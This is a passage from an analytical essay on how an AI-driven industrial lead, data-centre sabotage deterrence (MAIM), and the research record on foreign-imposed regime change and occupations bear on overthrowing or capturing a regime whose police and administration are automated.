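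Cheap drones and robots spread faster than fighter aircraft, so the F-35 may be a poor guide. How much a lead matters depends heavily on how quickly industry could expand. Suppose two equal states start building self-reproducing factories, one of them six months before the other. If factories doubled every year, which was Forethought's initial estimate, the earlier state would have about 1.4 times as many and, under the square law, twice the fighting strength. The later state could still defend itself behind a strait or a mountain range. If factories doubled every month, the earlier state would have 64 times as many and more than 4,000 times the strength, and terrain would make no difference.

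A regime this far ahead could still face neighbours with nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument applies to them too, so the regime might be safe from foreign invasion but unable to conquer the other nuclear powers. Forethought adds that a state could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system.

### Sabotage before a lead becomes decisive

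States that feared a rival was about to pull ahead in AI could attack its projects while they still had the means. They could begin by spying on the projects and tampering with them covertly. If that failed, they could hack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that each state would expect this response, so none would bid for dominance. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They also argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that the major powers are already in this situation.

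Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf give some support to the claim that data centres are easy to attack. But the countries hit had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack by the United States or China on the other's data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers.

Governments would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the proposal requires. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but cannot detect a better training method. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that a rival is on the verge of dominance, and that spies would notice it 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. About 85% of their alarms would then be false, and a government that acted on each one would start several needless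 confrontations for every real threat it stopped.

MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, identifies a further assumption in *Refining MAIM*. Outsiders must be able to detect a project's progress at a point when stopping it would still prevent AI smarter than humans. If the dangerous step came suddenly or needed little equipment, sabotage would come too late.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to spies and hackers, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes and would be highly unstable. Karl Mueller notes that covert sabotage is hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because a government may not know who was responsible. Rivals might then often attack one another's projects, including harmless ones.

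AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that the pressure to sabotage comes from the prospect of superintelligence and would exist without the proposal, and that agreed limits and other stabilising measures would at least channel it. This reply is reasonable about the motive for sabotage, but it does not resolve the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress.

Other analysts want to reduce the motive itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough that neither an attack nor a rival's breakthrough would be decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches could help several capable states survive, and only such states could overthrow an automated regime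 from outside.

Threats of sabotage would do little for people already living under such a regime. They are meant to deter bids for dominance over other states, but a ruler could automate his police and ministries with AI well short of superintelligence. He might even accept limits on his most advanced projects in return for being left alone at home. A dictator who feared a democracy's lead could also sabotage its data centres, delaying the advantage that might have let it remove him.

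## What follows conquest: occupation, new rulers and the captured machinery of control

An outsider that defeats a dictator's army has to decide who will govern the country next. The Allies destroyed the Nazi regime in 1945, and two very different states replaced it. The American, British and French zones became a democracy in 1949. In the Soviet zone, a communist party backed by Soviet troops set up a dictatorship that lasted until 1989. The two populations had lived under the same governments and suffered the same defeat, so most of the difference came from what their conquerors wanted.

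More recent conquerors have struggled to build stable governments. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya the old regime was easy to remove but hard to replace.

### Civil war after an imposed change

Alexander Downes, who compiled the list of leaders removed by foreign governments, compared countries year by year from 1816 to 2008, when there were about 100 such removals. *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Bunk's extract from an essay Downes published in 2011, reports that more than 40% of the countries whose leaders were removed had a civil war within ten years.

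That is about 5% a year. James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, in about 6,600 country-years, a rate that would give an average country about an 18% chance of civil war over a decade. The gap overstates the effect of the interventions, because invaders tend to choose countries that are weak or already in turmoil. Downes allowed for such differences and still found a higher risk where the foreign power had installed a new leader, but not where it had restored a ruler who had recently lost power.

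Sometimes the civil war is part of removing the old regime. In 1919 a Romanian invasion drove out Hungary's communist government, and the next ruler, Miklós Horthy, killed about 5,000 supposed communists and their supporters. The Cato Institute's *Catastrophic Success*, a notice for a talk on Downes's book, gives two further causes of civil war, which are that the defeated army falls apart and that the new government answers to a foreign power. Downes also argues, as quoted by Farrell (2011) in *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, that invaders favour some groups over others while usually knowing little about the country's politics.

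Foreign control over a new ruler can cause another war, as it did in Congo. Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila take power there in 1997. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan officers around him, and in 1998 he sent them home. Rwanda invaded again, and several other African states joined the war. France had an easier task in Gabon in 1964, when its troops put President Léon M'ba back in office within days of a coup. He still had a working state, and he remained president until he died in 1967.

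Tanzania's invasion of Uganda ended Idi Amin's killings but did not lead to a stable democracy. Uganda had four governments in the 20 months after Amin's overthrow. Milton Obote, whom Amin had ousted almost ten years earlier, returned to the presidency after a disputed election in December 1980. A civil war followed that, by most estimates, killed at least 100,000 people. The rebel leader Yoweri Museveni took Kampala in 1986 and still rules Uganda.

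Imposed regime changes do not reliably make the invader safer either. In *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, Barry Hashimoto (2017) reviewed Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke's study of later conflict between the invading state and its target. Where they found that imposed changes increased conflict, the increase was 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year. Hashimoto thinks it is reasonable to conclude that there was virtually no effect. He also doubts that such data can settle the question, because states that overthrow each other's rulers are already enemies and would probably have clashed anyway.

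In *Taking the Gamble*, a reply to Downes's essay, Fearon questions Downes's measures of success, which were how long the new leader survived and whether he left office by regular means. Fearon argues that the American government cared little about how long Libya's first leader after Muammar Gaddafi lasted, and more about whether later leaders would be better than Gaddafi on average. The objection is fair, but it does little to show that regime change succeeded in Libya, where rival governments were fighting each other by 2014.

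### When democracy follows

The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a policy brief by Downes and Jonathan Monten, covers every imposed regime change of the twentieth century. On average, the target countries became little more democratic than similar countries that had not been invaded. Democracies were no better at spreading democracy than autocracies, and the United States was no better than other democracies.

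According to the brief, the least promising approach is to remove a leader and leave his institutions in place. The new leader often has little support of his own, depends on the foreign power and fears losing a free election. Interveners did better when they built new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, but only where conditions already favoured democracy. The full study, *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013), examines 70 cases and identifies three such conditions: a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and earlier experience of representative government. The countries that are easiest to invade usually lack these conditions.

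Interveners also succeeded when they restored a democracy, as the Allies did in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Germany's invasion had removed those countries' governments only a few years earlier, so these cases are weak evidence of how a country would fare after a long dictatorship.

The estimated benefit of institution-building depends on which countries are compared. Mark Peceny (2014) notes in a review that institution-building had a strong positive relationship with democracy across all 6,618 observations in the data. The relationship was much weaker, and significant only at the 10% level, when Monten and Downes compared each country only with others that resembled it before the intervention. Chance alone would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. Peceny agrees that the second comparison deserves more weight, since interveners do not choose countries at random.

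Peceny is less happy with the list of cases, which includes only forcible removals of a leader. It leaves out the foreign intervention that ended Bosnia's war and American pressure on friendly governments, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. Adding such cases might make intervention look better, though adding failed attempts, such as American support for the rebels in Angola, might make it look worse. He expects the additions to roughly cancel out but says nobody can be sure.

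In a published exchange with Downes and Monten, William Nomikos challenged the classification (Nomikos, Downes and Monten 2013, *Correspondence*). He recoded some of the cases as "foreign-imposed democratization" and analysed the effect of that category separately. Recoding can change the results a lot when there are so few cases. Suppose eight of 20 interveners that tried to build a democracy succeeded, a rate of 40%. Excluding five of the failures as not serious attempts would raise the rate to 53%. Researchers who know how each case ended may also find it easy to judge the failures less serious.

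### Four occupations compared

American leaders cited West Germany and Japan to argue that Iraq could become a democracy. Early in the occupation, Bellin (2004) warned against drawing that lesson from those cases in *The Iraqi Intervention and Democracy in Comparative Historical Perspective*. The troop figures in the table are approximate and count only foreign soldiers.

| Country | Foreign troops per 1,000 inhabitants | Length of foreign control | Earlier elected government | Outcome |
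|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 100 in the American zone in 1945, far fewer within a year | Military government until 1949, full sovereignty in 1955 | Democracy from 1919 to 1933 | Stable democracy |
| Japan | 5 | 1945 to 1952 | Party cabinets for much of 1918 to 1932 | Stable democracy |
| Iraq | 6 to 7 in 2003 | Formal occupation until 2004, American troops until 2011 | A weak parliament under the monarchy, until 1958 | Civil war, then regular elections; Freedom House still rated it "Not Free" in 2025 |
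| Afghanistan | Under 1 in 2002, 5 in 2011 | Foreign troops from 2001 to 2021, alongside an Afghan government | Two parliamentary elections in the 1960s | The Taliban returned to power in 2021 |

The length of foreign control explains little about whether an occupation succeeds, since the occupation of Japan lasted under seven years and the failed intervention in Afghanistan lasted 20. The number of foreign troops doesn't explain much either, because occupied Japan had about as many per inhabitant as Iraq.

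Wealth and earlier institutions fit the four cases better. Germany and Japan had industrial economies, trained officials and politicians with parliamentary experience. The National Interest's *Imperial Liberalism* calls West Germany's democracy "first and foremost a German event", since Germans wrote its constitution. Americans drafted Japan's, but Japanese politicians made it work. By 2008 it had never been amended, and *Constitution Making in Occupied States*, published that year, described it as about to become the most stable written constitution in history. Burkman's *Democracy in Japan* looks for the roots of Japanese democracy well before the occupation. Commoners had gained literacy and wealth under the shoguns, the military rulers who governed until 1868.

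Cora Sol Goldstein thinks the scale of the defeat mattered most. Germans and Japanese had suffered a catastrophe and could no longer resist, while the 2001 war in Afghanistan was a limited campaign against terrorists that left Afghan society able to fight the foreigners. But East Germans suffered the same catastrophe as West Germans and got a dictatorship, so total defeat seems to make a population easier to reshape without determining the result.

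An outside threat might also help by giving the new government and the occupier a reason to keep working together. *An Occupation with Democratization*, a dissertation on Japan, Korea and Germany after each world war, found that imposed democracies were more likely to last when they faced such a threat. West Germany and Japan feared the Soviet Union. But South Korea did too, and had a hostile army on its border, yet it was a dictatorship for most of the four decades after 1948.

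Four countries are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, particularly as West Germany and Japan had nearly all the advantages. The 70 cases that Monten and Downes studied are better evidence, and they support the explanations based on wealth, homogeneity and earlier representative government.

Occupiers also differed in how they treated the old state. In Japan they governed through the existing ministries. In May 2003 the American administrator in Iraq, Paul Bremer, dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs. About 400,000 soldiers lost their positions, and some joined the insurgency. Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself when its men went home.

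In Afghanistan the United States paid for new security forces that numbered about 300,000 on paper, including the police. American troops began their final withdrawal in 2021, and within ten days that August the Taliban took nearly every provincial capital and then Kabul. Many government units surrendered or made deals without much fighting, as Taliban units had done 20 years earlier.

According to the Belfer Center's brief, the war in Iraq killed about 4,500 American soldiers and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated that about 176,000 people had died in the war in Afghanistan by 2021, including some 46,000 civilians. Saddam had killed on a similar scale, including at least 50,000 people in his 1988 campaign against the Kurds. Nobody can know how many more he would have killed if he had stayed in power.

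### How many soldiers an occupation needs

In 1995 James Quinlivan, whose work on coup-proofing came up earlier, compared past efforts to keep order in unstable countries. The hardest cases, such as the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had needed about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 adopted that figure as a minimum. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so the rule implies

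20 × 25,000 = 500,000

The United States and its allies had about 160,000 troops in Iraq in the summer of 2003, or 6.4 per 1,000 inhabitants. A force of half a million would have been roughly the size of the entire active-duty US Army, which also had to rotate its units home. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, had told Congress before the war that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, but civilian leaders at the Pentagon rejected his estimate.

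The rule counts local police and soldiers as well as foreign ones. If the 400,000 Iraqi soldiers had stayed in service and obeyed the occupiers, the total would have been about 22 per 1,000. The actual total reached about that level by late 2007, with some 170,000 American troops and 440,000 Iraqi soldiers and police. Violence fell sharply in the same period. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro credit both the extra American troops and the Sunni fighters who changed sides, and think neither would have been enough alone.

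Friedman studied 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War and found that those with more troops per inhabitant tended to be more successful, but he found no threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants or at any other ratio. Analysts also disagree about whether to count the whole population or only the people living in violent areas. In Japan about five foreign soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants were enough, because the Japanese police and ministries continued to police and administer the country.

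### When the state is made of machines

No conqueror has captured an internally automated regime, so the rest of this section relies on reasoning and a few historical parallels. The victor might find the regime's robots and surveillance records destroyed, locked, or intact and usable.

If the war or the ruler had destroyed the automated systems of control, the victor would have to govern with his own forces. He could not keep the existing officials in place, as the Americans did in Japan, because there would be few of them. But he would not have 400,000 armed men to put out of work, as the Americans did in Iraq. After years of constant surveillance, the population would also have few weapons or organisations with which to resist him or form a government.

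The ruler could lock the system by deleting its passwords, leaving the victor with useless hardware, unreadable files and possibly robots that went on fighting. In 1945 Nazi officials sent their party's membership cards to a paper mill near Munich to be destroyed, but the mill's owner did not pulp them, and the Americans used them to identify party members. An automated system could erase such records in minutes, and nobody could disobey the order. That would protect the regime's servants from justice, but it would also keep the files from the next ruler.

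A victor that captured the system intact would need far fewer people to occupy the country. For a country of 25 million, the rule of thumb requires 500,000 security personnel. If captured machines did 90% of the security work, that number would fall to 50,000, and at 99% it would fall to 5,000. The victor's own robots could also reduce the number, but the captured system would come with years of records on every inhabitant.

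Occupiers have had to bargain partly because they were short of troops. The Americans planned to choose Iraq's interim parliament through local caucuses. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's leading Shia cleric, demanded direct elections, and in January 2004 tens of thousands of his supporters marched through Baghdad. The Americans could not risk a Shia revolt on top of the Sunni insurgency, and Iraqis elected a parliament a year later. An occupier with a loyal robot police force could have ignored the march or prevented it.

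Conquerors have taken over parts of a dictator's apparatus before. From 1945 to 1950 the Soviet secret police held about 28,000 people in the former Nazi camp at Buchenwald, and some 7,000 of them died. American forces used Saddam Hussein's prison at Abu Ghraib, where their guards tortured and humiliated Iraqi detainees. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban controlled databases of fingerprints and iris scans, built with help from foreign donors, that they could use to track down former officials.

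A conqueror could also pass the system to a local ruler. Hashimoto's review describes Downes and O'Rourke's argument that puppet leaders last longer when an autocratic intervener gives them repressive institutions, as in the Soviet sphere during the Cold War. An automated police force would be a very strong repressive institution. If the foreign power kept the passwords, its puppet could not break away as Kabila did, and the foreign power would in effect rule the country. If it handed them over, the new ruler would be as secure against his own people as the old one.

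Some victors would have good reasons to dismantle the system. They could not easily tell whether the captured software still secretly served the old ruler, so wiping it would be safer than trusting it. A democracy would also face objections to keeping the system from its own courts, press and voters. But a democracy could install its own software and keep the machines running until order returned, with no obvious date to stop.

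Rich countries have had better prospects after an imposed regime change, but their wealth came from educated workers whom any government needed. Wealth would be a less encouraging sign in an automated country. If machines produced it, the country might be closer to an oil monarchy than to West Germany, because whoever controlled the machines could pay for the state without taxing anyone.

Several conquerors could share control of the captured system, so that none could use it alone. The four powers occupying Germany tried something similar with the Allied Control Council, which could act only unanimously. The council stopped working in March 1948, when the Soviet delegation walked out, and each side went on running its own part of the country.
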